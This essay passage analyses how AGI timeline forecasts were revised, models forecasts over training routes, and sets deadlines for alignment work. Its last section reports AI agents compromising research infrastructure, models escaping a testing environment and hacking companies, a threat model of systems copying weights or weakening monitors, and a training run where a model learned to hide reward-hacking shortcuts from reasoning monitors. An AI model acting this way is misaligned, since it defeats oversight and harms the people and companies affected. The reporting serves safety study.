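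Forecasts also changed because models had scored higher than forecasters expected on some benchmarks, mainly a set of competition maths problems and a broad set of exam questions. One reader replied that both scores came from fairly simple techniques and a lot of compute. If compute was the bottleneck, automating researchers wouldn't speed progress up many times over.

Cotra also counted the 2022 finding by Hoffmann and colleagues, that companies should train smaller models on more data, as a reason for needing more data than expected. On its own, this implies a later date. The 2020 calculation took the model's size from the brain and then worked out how much data a model of that size needs, and the finding raised that amount. A forecaster who starts from a target loss would instead infer an earlier date, because the new recipe reaches any given loss with less compute.

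Of the revisions on record, Cotra's was probably influenced most by beliefs about the training method. She changed her forecast mainly because she reconsidered which kind of training would be enough, not because a company had announced a new kind.

### Reasoning models and the apparent stall

Reasoning models, which arrived with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, were the largest change of method since chatbots, but they had little visible effect on the dates of the two forecasters with the fullest records. By their group's strict definition of AGI, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in both February 2024 and January 2025. Eli Lifland's moved from 2035 in mid-2024 to 2032 in December, but the AI Futures Project attributes this to early output from its own forecasting model and to higher scores than expected on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research. Reasoning models may have helped produce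 those scores, in which case the new method moved Lifland's date only through its results.

Kokotajlo's decision not to change his forecast may have been reasonable. Someone who expects AGI in three years must already assume that companies will find improvements of about this size, so finding one is no reason to change the date.

GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 then disappointed many people despite their size. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028. His main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work, but he suspected that "events like the pretraining slowdown" had made the argument more convincing.

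*How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a 2025 essay, argues that most people hadn't lengthened their timelines nearly enough. Its premise is that if evidence that pretraining scales had shortened someone's timeline, evidence that it no longer scales should lengthen it. The essay says people need not return all the way to their old dates, because longer reasoning and better algorithms had turned out to be more powerful than expected, and models were by then closer to being able to do AI research.

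The symmetry is looser than the essay suggests. The shifts from good and bad news must balance only after each is weighted by how likely the news seemed beforehand, so someone who was almost sure that scaling would continue should revise their forecast much more after a stall than after another success. The essay's criticism is therefore stronger for confident believers in scaling. However, the abilities that GPT-4 gained from scaling still count towards AGI, even though GPT-4.5 disappointed.

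One reply to the essay was that pretraining only has to scale until it produces a model that reinforcement learning can turn into a good enough AI researcher, after which AI would help find whatever comes next. The author partly agreed, but still thought a large revision was due. A stall in pretraining would hardly matter if GPT-4-sized models were nearly good enough for this, but it would matter a great deal if reaching that point took several more generations.

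Another reply was that GPT-4.5 had been a weak test. According to one commenter's figures, the largest training systems grow about 12-fold every two years, so those of 2028 to 2030 would have 1,700 to 3,500 times the compute of the system behind the original GPT-4. GPT-4.5 was about a third of the way along that path on a logarithmic scale. People were mostly comparing it with newer models, which probably had about a third of its compute. A disappointing result from a threefold increase is weak evidence about the effect of the projected 120- to 250-fold increase. GPT-4.5 also hadn't been trained as a reasoning model, and the usual servers of the time had too little memory for such a large model to reason at length. The next generation of servers had about nine times as much memory.

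A commenter who agreed with the essay replied that nobody yet knew whether the later stages of training would scale as pretraining had, because reinforcement learning is often unstable on complex tasks.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, puts pretraining loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. People who thought pretraining progress had slowed were therefore right about most of OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5 was the exception. It convinced many people that progress had stalled, even though extra compute had clearly reduced its loss, to about the same level as that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026.

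The slowdown also ended soon. Cotra and Denain place the start of the faster improvement in February 2026, about a year after the dispute. Anyone who had lengthened their timeline because they thought pretraining was finished would by then have had a reason to shorten it again. (Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though the models don't all split text into tokens the same way and OpenAI says its test set is small.)

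### GPT-5 and the later dates of 2025

GPT-5's release in August 2025 led Ryan Greenblatt to expect full automation of AI research and development later than before. At the start of the year, Greenblatt had given this a 25% chance by the beginning of 2029 and a 50% chance by the beginning of 2033. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered these to 15% and 45%.

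Greenblatt had thought it plausible that a big increase in reinforcement learning, together with larger training runs, would produce eight-hour time horizons by August. METR first measured GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours. Horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer term, so progress had sped up by less than Greenblatt thought possible. The speedup also looked consistent with a single jump when OpenAI released o3.

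Greenblatt's new forecast starts with a doubling time of about 170 days. At that rate, AI would succeed on 80% of month-long tasks in four years, or about August 2029. Greenblatt then guessed that AI would need another two years to fully automate research engineering, and a further three months to a year and a half to automate all of AI research. These add up to a date between late 2031 and early 2033, which fits a 45% chance by the start of 2033.

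Part of this revision came from what GPT-5 seemed to show about the training method. Companies had increased reinforcement learning enormously and trained several models much larger than GPT-4, without any very large jump in ability. GPT-5 also probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model, which suggested that OpenAI expected more from additional reinforcement learning than from additional pretraining. Greenblatt concluded that full automation before 2028 would probably take a fairly large breakthrough, not just steady progress with known methods.

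Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5 mostly reduced the chance he gave to very early dates. His probability for 2029 fell by two fifths, but his probability for 2033 fell by only a tenth. One reader thought he had read too much into a single release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to match its rivals cheaply while it developed better models. That was a good objection, given what models did over the following months.

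Kokotajlo discussed timelines with Greenblatt that month and moved from 2028 to the end of 2029. By November Kokotajlo said "around 2030", because events were running somewhat behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was December 2030. Lifland moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, after correcting errors in the group's model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Lifland then moved to 2035 in November because of early results from the new AI Futures Model.

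### The reversal in 2026

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares successive forecasts from 13 named people, Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. It includes forecasters who have published at least two precise dates for roughly the same milestone, the point when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch acknowledges that this definition fits some of the forecasters only loosely.

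Most forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and the beginning of 2025. Over the next year, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved later, and only Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Everyone who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved earlier. FutureSearch associates these phases with the companies whose models were attracting attention at the time, most recently Anthropic, and doesn't mention training methods.

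The reasons forecasters gave for revising their dates in spring 2026 were nearly all about results. On 2 April, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI came forward by about a year and a half. Time horizons had kept growing fast as new models came out, so Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. The group gave a little weight to company researchers' repeated claims that automated AI research was near.

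Greenblatt reversed course at about the same time, raising the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to just under 30% in the Redwood Research post on easily verified software tasks. The estimate had been 25% in early 2025. Several models in a row had exceeded Greenblatt's expectations, and in one experiment AI agents had completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on a software project.

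Greenblatt's post also predicted that companies would greatly increase their training compute in 2026, probably mostly for pretraining, and that this would produce large returns. The prediction mattered because Greenblatt thought models still had poor judgement in many fields, and that judgement improves mainly through pretraining or reinforcement learning in the same field. The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February fits the prediction well. Greenblatt's prediction is one of the few cases in which a view about the training method led a forecaster to expect faster progress before most of the results were in.

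By August, with coding uplift and revenue added to the calculation, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland and colleagues called the overall change slight. The update did include one new fact about training, that a company has to spend time retraining a model before it benefits from better algorithms. Adding this to the simulation slowed the predicted progress after the Automated Coder, when AI would be improving itself.

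The largest recent revision came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo also moved to 2027, having previously given even odds of reaching that milestone before 2029, according to Lifland and colleagues. METR's finding was about the speed of research and AI's part in it, and didn't reveal a new training method.

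Mowshowitz thought the dates had moved in the right direction but complained that people should have revised them sooner, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace for months.

### How far each kind of news moved the dates

Revisions measured in years are hard to compare, because a ten-year change to a date 28 years away may be no more dramatic than a one-year change to a date three years away. This table therefore also shows how much each revision changed the remaining wait, counted from the time of the revision. Dates given only as a year are taken as the middle of that year.

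| Revised | Forecaster and milestone | Old median | New median | Change in the wait | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Cotra, transformative AI | 2050 | 2040 | 35% shorter | Lower bar, cheaper training |
| July 2022 | Lifland, AGI | 2060 | 2050 | 25% shorter | Benchmark results |
| December 2024 | Lifland, AGI | 2035 | 2032 | 30% shorter | New forecasting model, benchmark results |
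| February 2025 | Kokotajlo, AGI | 2027 | 2028 | 40% longer | Benchmark gaps, pretraining slowdown |
| August 2025 | Greenblatt, automated AI research | Start of 2033 | About autumn 2033 | 10% longer | Slower results, weaker returns to training |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo, AGI | 2028 | End of 2029 | 55% longer | Discussion with Greenblatt |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | 40% shorter | Results |
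| April 2026 | Lifland, Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | 30% shorter | Results |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | 35% shorter | New estimation methods |
| August 2026 | Lifland, Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | 10% shorter | New estimation methods |
| November 2026 | Lifland, Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2030 | 2027 | 80% shorter | METR's report on Anthropic |

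Greenblatt's new median is an interpolation between the two published probabilities, assuming that the chance keeps rising at the same rate after 2033.

Cotra in 2022, and Kokotajlo and Greenblatt in 2025, gave knowledge of the training method as one reason for revising their dates. Their expected wait changed by 10% to 40%, which was ten years for Cotra and a year or less for the other two. Revisions caused mainly by better results usually changed the wait by 25% to 40%, or about a year and a half to ten years, though METR's report changed Lifland's by much more. So news about the method hasn't moved dates further than ordinary results have. The effect of the method alone was probably smaller than the full change in each case, because all three forecasters also had other reasons, and the method was only a background influence on Kokotajlo.

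The two kinds of news are also hard to separate, because forecasters often have to infer the method from the results, as Greenblatt did with GPT-5. If a company announced exactly how it would train its next three models, forecasters might revise their dates much more than any did in the table, but no company has done this.

Eleven revisions by four people are too few to give a reliable average, and they aren't independent. In her 2022 update, Cotra thanks Kokotajlo for discussions about training with quick feedback. Lifland moved to 2038 by January 2024 partly because he had thought more about Cotra's update, and to 2035 later that year partly because he had spent time with people who expected AGI sooner. Kokotajlo has lengthened a forecast after an argument from Lifland and again after a conversation with Greenblatt, and he partly deferred to both on coding uplift. Redwood Research's *What's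 up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion. Mother Jones describes the wider circle as "a small world" and notes that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano.

The direction of the revisions also suggests that these forecasters react slowly, or together. FutureSearch notes that forecasters who have taken all the evidence into account shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go. Lifland has moved his date ten times since 2021, first five times earlier, then twice later, then three times earlier. If each move were equally likely to go either way, the chance of two or fewer changes of direction would be 9%. Kokotajlo's eleven moves since 2018 also changed direction only twice, and the chance of that few changes is 5%. These tests are crude, because the two people influence each other and a well-calibrated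 forecaster may move a date later in many small steps and earlier in a few large ones.

Much of the evidence also came from one organisation, METR. Its time horizons contributed to the revisions of August 2025 and April 2026, and its report on Anthropic was the main cause of November's, so a flaw in its measurements could have misled several forecasters at once. Ramez Naam, using OpenAI's and Google's own data, concluded in the same month that forecasters should revise in the opposite direction.

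## Calculating how knowledge of the training method changes a forecast

None of these forecasters learned for certain how a company would train the first AGI, so their revisions show only how hints about the method changed their dates. To calculate the effect of knowing the method, a forecaster needs a separate date forecast for each method and the probability that each one produces AGI first.

### The weighted average

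The overall forecast is the average of the separate forecasts, weighted by those probabilities:

P(AGI by year t) = w₁ × F₁(t) + w₂ × F₂(t) + w₃ × F₃(t)

F₁(t) is the chance that AGI arrives by year t if the first AGI comes from the scaled current method, and w₁ is the chance that it comes from that method. F₂ and w₂ are the same quantities for the extended current method, and F₃ and w₃ for a new method. The weights add up to 100%. The F's don't have to reach 100%, because AGI may never arrive.

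The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any survey or model. The medians are calculated as if the probability rises steadily between the dates shown.

| Case | Weight | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2032 | By end of 2035 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled current method | 50% | 30% | 60% | 75% | 90% | Mid-2030 |
| Extended current method | 30% | 8% | 30% | 50% | 75% | End of 2032 |
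| New method | 20% | 0% | 5% | 12% | 25% | After 2035 |
| **Overall forecast** | | 17% | 40% | 55% | 73% | Mid-2032 |
| Scaled method ruled out | | 5% | 20% | 35% | 55% | Spring 2035 |

The overall probability for 2030 is 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 5, or 40%. If this forecaster learned that the scaled method will produce the first AGI, the probability would rise to 60% and the median would move two years earlier. If the forecaster learned that it won't, the other two weights would rise from 30% and 20% to 60% and 40%, the probability for 2030 would fall to 20%, and the median would move almost three years later.

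The good news shortens the expected wait, counted from December 2026, by 37%, and the bad news lengthens it by 54%. Past revisions made partly because of the training method changed the wait by 10% to 40%, which is roughly what one would expect if forecasters had been reacting to partial evidence.

The example also uses a smaller gap between routes than many people expect. Sarma and colleagues put arrival by the extended route in the mid-2030s to the 2040s, while the example's median is the end of 2032. With their later dates, learning the route would change the forecast more.

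### Why the expected change is zero

The forecaster in the example has a 50% chance of going up to 60% and a 50% chance of going down to 20%, which average to the starting figure of 40%. The average is also 40% if the forecaster will learn exactly which of the three routes is right. The changes for 2030 are then +20 points with probability 50%, −10 with probability 30% and −35 with probability 20%, and they sum to zero when weighted by their probabilities.

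This is always true, whatever numbers the forecaster starts with. AGI arrives by 2030 either together with some piece of evidence E or without it, so

P(AGI by 2030) = P(E) × P(AGI by 2030 | E) + P(not E) × P(AGI by 2030 | not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each is. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, with an example from the witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of accused women, noticed that the accusers took both running away and staying as proof of guilt, reasoning that the devil must have held back a woman who stayed. A forecaster can make the same mistake about training methods. If someone would shorten their timeline whether a huge pretraining run succeeded or failed (because failure would make companies look harder for something better), they should already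 have the shorter timeline.

*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) works through a case with a range of possible success rates. An analyst doesn't know how often a process succeeds, thinks rates near 50% are the most plausible, and plans two trials. The analyst gives a 30% chance to two successes, 40% to one and 30% to none, after which the estimated success rate would be 67%, 50% or 33%, respectively. Weighted by their chances, these estimates average 50%, the same as before the trials. The possible later distributions also average to the starting one at every point. The same is true of a timeline forecast, so the rule holds for 2028 and 2035 as well as for 2030.

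The average of the possible new medians can differ from the current median. In the example, the two possible medians, mid-2030 and spring 2035, average to late 2032, about five months after the starting median. Cumulative probability rises more slowly in the later years, so losing a given amount of probability delays the median by more than gaining the same amount brings it forward. This difference is not a reason to lengthen a forecast now.

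The possible changes to a forecast can also differ greatly in size while averaging zero. Suppose someone gives the scaled method 90%, the extended method 6% and a new method 4%, and keeps the same dates for each method. Their figure for 2030 is 56%. Learning that the scaled method was used would raise it by 4 points, and learning that it was not would lower it by 36. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, the forum's reference page on the rule, describes this balance between a likely small shift and an unlikely large one.

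Learning something new makes a rational forecaster more certain, on average. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that the expected movement in a rational person's beliefs equals the expected fall in their uncertainty, when both are measured suitably. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, uncertainty is p × (1 − p) and movement is the square of the change in p. A forecast of 40% has an uncertainty of 0.24. Learning whether the scaled method suffices moves that forecast up or down by 0.2, so the expected movement is 0.04 and the expected uncertainty afterwards is 0.20.

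That reduces the uncertainty by only a sixth, and learning the exact route would reduce it by about a fifth. Someone who knew for certain that the scaled method would work would still be at 60% for 2030, which is as uncertain as 40%, because the date would still depend on how much compute the method needs and how fast companies can supply it. Most of the doubt about 2030 in this example is therefore about timing within a route.

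### A clue that could mislead

In practice forecasters get clues, which can turn up under any route. Suppose a clue has an 80% chance of appearing if the scaled method is the right one, 40% if the extended method is, and 20% if AGI needs a new method. Multiplying each chance by the route's weight, and dividing by the total, gives the new weights:

| Route | Weight before | Chance of the clue | Product | Weight if it appears | Weight if it doesn't |
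|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled current method | 50% | 80% | 40% | 71% | 23% |
| Extended current method | 30% | 40% | 12% | 21% | 41% |
| New method | 20% | 20% | 4% | 7% | 36% |
| Total | 100% | | 56% | 100% | 100% |

With the new weights, the probability for 2030 is about 50% if the clue appears and 28% if it doesn't. The median moves to January 2031 if it appears and to spring 2034 if it doesn't. The clue has a 56% chance of appearing, so the average of the two probabilities, weighted by that chance, is 0.56 × 50 + 0.44 × 28, or about 40%, which matches the original forecast.

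The strength of a clue depends on the ratio between the chances, here 4 to 2 to 1. If the chances were 90%, 85% and 80%, seeing the clue would raise the 2030 figure by one point. A higher score on next year's coding benchmark is probably a weak clue like this, since nearly everyone expects scores to rise.

A second clue as strong as the original would raise the figure from 50% to 55%, but only if it were independent of the first. If two laboratories report the same gain because both bought the same new chips, the second report adds much less.

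### Attempts to measure such updates

No published study has asked people for an AGI date under each training route. The closest is a 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked 8 people with experience in AI or AI forecasting, and 10 superforecasters, how particular test results would change their forecasts. They were predicting whether growth in effective compute would triple in speed, with as much growth in some two-year period before 2029 as in the six years from the start of 2018.

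The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The participants then assumed that AI had done better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%, which narrowed the gap from 12 points to 2.5. Under the zero-change rule, someone whose forecast rises from 8% to 18% on this condition can't give the condition more than a 44% chance (8/18). If they give it 25%, they have to lower their forecast to about 5% if it doesn't happen.

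Assuming that AI had beaten people on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, changed neither group's forecasts much. Many forecasters already expected this by 2027. The groups disagreed when they assumed that a panel of experts had agreed that AI can replace human researchers. Under that assumption, the expert forecasters thought a threefold speedup more likely than not, while some superforecasters were still much more sceptical.

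The pilot also asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use in a year. The superforecasters' median probabilities were all below 0.5% and the experts' were all above 18%. A gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold speedup. The sample was tiny, only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

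In an earlier study by the institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about an AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

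One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR or a similar group would show that an AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress on many capabilities were weak cruxes. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100 (median probabilities of 90% and 88%). But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

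To compare questions, the researchers measured the value of information, which is how far the answer would move a person's forecast on average, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. They express it as a percentage of what the person would learn from being told the outcome itself. At least half of each group had at least one question that scored 5% to 10% or more. In their example of a question with such a score, a worried participant whose forecast is 25% gives the crux a 20% chance of happening. The forecast would fall to 6.2% if the crux happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't.

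*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applied the same measure to questions drawn from interviews with 24 people. Among questions with an answer by 2030, eight superforecasters found the interview questions nine times more informative on average than popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The most informative question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths with an ineffectual response, averaged 6.3%. A popular question about AI reaching parity with human intelligence scored 0.14%. Results varied a lot between people, and at least one respondent learned little or nothing from each question.

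On that scale, the illustrative forecaster would get about 13% from knowing whether the scaled method suffices and about 4% from the noisy clue. The 13% is about twice the value of the best question in *Conditional Trees*, and the 4% is in the ordinary range for a good question. The comparison is loose because those studies were about extinction and catastrophe, and because the 13% follows from numbers chosen for the example.

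In all of these studies, people had to imagine the evidence. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026), by Parry, Williams and colleagues, examined what people did when evidence arrived. Its 77 forecasters predicted the result of a trial in which novices tried three laboratory tasks needed to rebuild a virus, with or without help from language models. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI help would complete all three tasks, but 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without AI.

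Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty people, almost half, didn't change their estimate, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The result had badly surprised most of them, but many other things have to happen between a novice's success in a laboratory and an outbreak, which is presumably why so many kept their estimate. News about a training method is also only indirect evidence of when transformative AI will arrive.

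### What to watch for

Four developments would tell forecasters something about the route, and each has an innocent explanation that weakens it.

| Clue | Route it favours | Why | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger pretraining run brings a large gain in ability | Scaled current method | This route needs the returns to size to continue | Better data or algorithms in the same run |
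| A released system keeps learning from its work | Extended current method | Companies would have found the ability that people most often call missing | Frequent retraining, or better notes |
| Fast progress on work that no computer can check | Scaled current method | Skills from checkable practice have to carry over for this route to reach AGI | Training directly on people's or other models' judgements |
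| Progress continues after compute growth slows | Extended method, and to a lesser degree a new one | New ideas would be providing gains that extra chips no longer provide | Cheaper versions of today's stages, or AI help with research |

The pretraining clue is better at distinguishing the current method from a new one than at distinguishing scaling from extending, because an extended system would still start with pretraining. Some of this evidence has already arrived, including the jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos, the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss and, for work that is hard to check, the Remote Labor Index. A forecaster whose weights already reflect those results shouldn't count them again. The next informative event would be a training run where outsiders can see both the size and the results.

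Continual learning is the trickiest clue because it can change both the weight on each route and the chance that a route succeeds by 2030. Suppose a company releases a system that learns on the job, and the illustrative forecaster moves the weights to 30% scaled, 60% extended and 10% new. If nothing else changes, the 2030 figure falls from 40% to 36.5%, because weight has moved to a slower route. But the extended route was slow largely because nobody had found the missing piece. If its own chance by 2030 rises from 30% to 55%, the overall figure becomes 51.5%, so a forecaster who updated only the weights would move the forecast in the wrong direction.

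A tester could distinguish real learning from retraining and notes by having the system work for one customer for a month, then comparing it on new tasks with a fresh copy that has the same notes. If the fresh copy does as well, the month of work made no lasting change to the system's weights.

Evidence about progress after compute growth slows may not arrive until around 2030, when company spending could level off. The absence of AGI by then would also be strong evidence about which method will produce it. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, the example's weights become 33% scaled, 35% extended and 32% new. The scaled method loses weight because it had the best chance of succeeding by then. The median moves from mid-2032 to mid-2035, even without a new discovery or a public failure.

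None of the four would give much warning of a brain-like method of the kind Steven Byrnes expects.

Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking long timelines if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or if AI systems do more than half of AI research. Ryan Greenblatt's experiment with months of useful software work arguably meets the first condition, at least for work that is easy to check. Both conditions are signs of capability and would raise the chance of early AGI under every route, since better research tools also help people find missing ideas.

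### Where the calculation is weakest

The formula requires routes that don't overlap, but real systems won't fit so neatly into one route. If a company went from retraining every few months to retraining daily, one forecaster might call the result scaling and another might call it continual learning, and they would update in opposite directions. Agreeing on the boundary beforehand would help, for example by counting a system as extended only if its weights change during use.

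The list of routes may also be incomplete. AGI might come from large teams of agents whose members are individually no better than today's, or from a method that AI researchers design and people don't fully understand. Adding a fourth route with a 10% weight, and shrinking the others in proportion, would leave the 2030 figure between 36% and 46%, however fast or slow that route is. A missing route therefore matters little if it is unlikely, but it is hard to know whether it is.

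The forecast also depends on why a route fails. The 20% figure for the case without scaling assumes that models keep improving and help researchers find what is missing. If the scaled method fails because models stop improving in 2027, they would help researchers less. Cutting the extended route's chance of success by 2030 from 30% to 20%, and the new route's from 5% to 3%, would lower the 20% figure to 13%.

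The weights are judgements. With the same dates as in the example, weights of 75%, 15% and 10% give a 50% chance by 2030, while weights of 25%, 40% and 35% give 29%, with a median in early 2034. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so discussion alone probably won't settle which set of weights is right.

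Learning the training method would end a disagreement that is only about the weights, but it might not help if people disagree about how soon a given method would succeed. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel give about a 20% overall chance of AGI by 2039. No choice of weights in the example can produce a figure that low, since even the new method on its own reaches 25% by 2035. Part of the difference comes from the panel's demanding definition of AGI. The rest must come from later dates for each method, and learning how the first AGI will be trained would not change those dates.

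## When alignment work has to be ready

The median AGI date is a poor deadline for alignment work. AGI is as likely to arrive before that date as after it, and a misaligned system could do lasting harm before anyone calls it AGI. Developers also need time to build a finished method into a training run.

### What sets the deadline

Alignment methods have to be ready before a company first trains, or first uses internally, a system that could do lasting harm if it were misaligned. Such a system might copy its own weights off the company's computers, weaken the software that monitors it, or influence the training of its successors. It could do any of these things before the public knew the system existed.

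AI systems have already caused security breaches before release. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI shut down a service it uses for training because AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. According to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, the Wall Street Journal reported in September that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies. A more capable system might do damage that is harder to reverse.

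The adoption time is the delay between having a method that works in research and using it in the training run that needs it. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe this delay at Google DeepMind, where they work on AGI safety. Probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for warning signs, were complex to add to Google's products because they affect many parts of the company's software. The team credits Google's safety framework with getting such work started well in advance. Other methods may take longer. For example, a company that wants to change its pretraining data has to wait for its next pretraining run.

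The date by which alignment work has to be ready is an early percentile of the forecast date of the dangerous event, minus the time needed to adopt the work. The percentile depends on how much risk of being late people will accept.

### Working out a date

The illustrative forecaster gave 50% to the scaled method, 30% to the extended method and 20% to a new one, for an overall 17% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. If that probability rises steadily from zero at the start of 2027, it reaches 10% in late February 2028. Alignment work then has to be ready by August 2027, almost five years before the forecaster's median date for AGI, if we use the AGI date as the date of the dangerous event, accept a 10% chance that the work is late, and allow six months for adoption.

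Knowing the training method changes the readiness date by these amounts:

| What the forecaster learns | Median AGI date | 10% date | Readiness date | Time left from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Mid-2032 | February 2028 | August 2027 | 9 months |
| The scaled method will produce AGI | Mid-2030 | End of August 2027 | March 2027 | 3 months |
| The scaled method won't produce AGI | Spring 2035 | September 2029 | March 2029 | 27 months |

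Confirming the scaled method moves the date by which alignment work has to be ready about six months earlier, while ruling it out moves the date about 18 months later. The shifts differ because the scaled method already accounts for 15 of the 17 percentage points of probability before 2029. Confirming it raises that probability from 17% to 30%, and ruling it out lowers it to 5%.

This asymmetry depends on the probability a person initially gives each training method. For someone who gives the scaled method 90%, confirming it moves the readiness date by less than a month, while ruling it out delays the date by about two years. For someone who gives the scaled method 25%, the extended method 40% and a new method 35%, the readiness date starts at May 2028. Confirming the scaled method brings that date forward by 14 months, and ruling it out delays it by 11 months. People who already think today's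 method has a good chance therefore have little reason to wait for confirmation before they start preparing.

With no new information about the training method, alignment work has to be ready by January 2027 if the acceptable chance of being late is 5%, by August 2027 if it is 10%, and by March 2029 if it is 25%. Accepting 25% instead of 10% delays the readiness date about as much as ruling out the scaled method would. Each extra month of adoption time moves the readiness date a month earlier.

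These dates also depend on the assumption of a steady rise. If only a third of the probability for 2027 and 2028 falls in 2027, the readiness date moves from August to November 2027.

The example's biggest simplification is using AGI as a stand-in for the dangerous event. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts put the 10th percentile date for the Automated Coder, an AI that an AI company would rather keep than its software engineers, between January and June 2027. Such an AI would probably have wide access to the company's code and training systems. If its arrival is the dangerous event and alignment work takes six months to adopt, the work has to be ready between July and December 2026, so the deadline has already passed or is passing now. The project's forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. Not every such system could do lasting harm, but the example's August 2027 date is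 probably not cautious.

### Which work depends on the training method

Researchers can currently monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Many had dismissed this technique because on easy tasks the written reasoning often doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Shah and Farquhar argue that it works on difficult tasks because the model can't complete them without writing out intermediate steps, so the important information has to appear in the text. The technique also depends on pretraining, because a model that started by predicting human writing tends to reason in language that people can follow.

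A developer can lose this source of information by accident. In one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts cover a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

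These figures imply that the model's reasoning would have given a misleading picture of progress. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, after the 26% increase, 126 at the end. It would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the 126. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen shortcuts fall by 10% when they had risen by 26%. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason. The run behind these figures was small and did not lead to a production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

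Training can also make a model's reasoning more informative. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights July 25* describes a technique that teaches models to admit in their reasoning when they exploit a flaw in the grading. The technique cut undetected exploitation from 88% to 6%.

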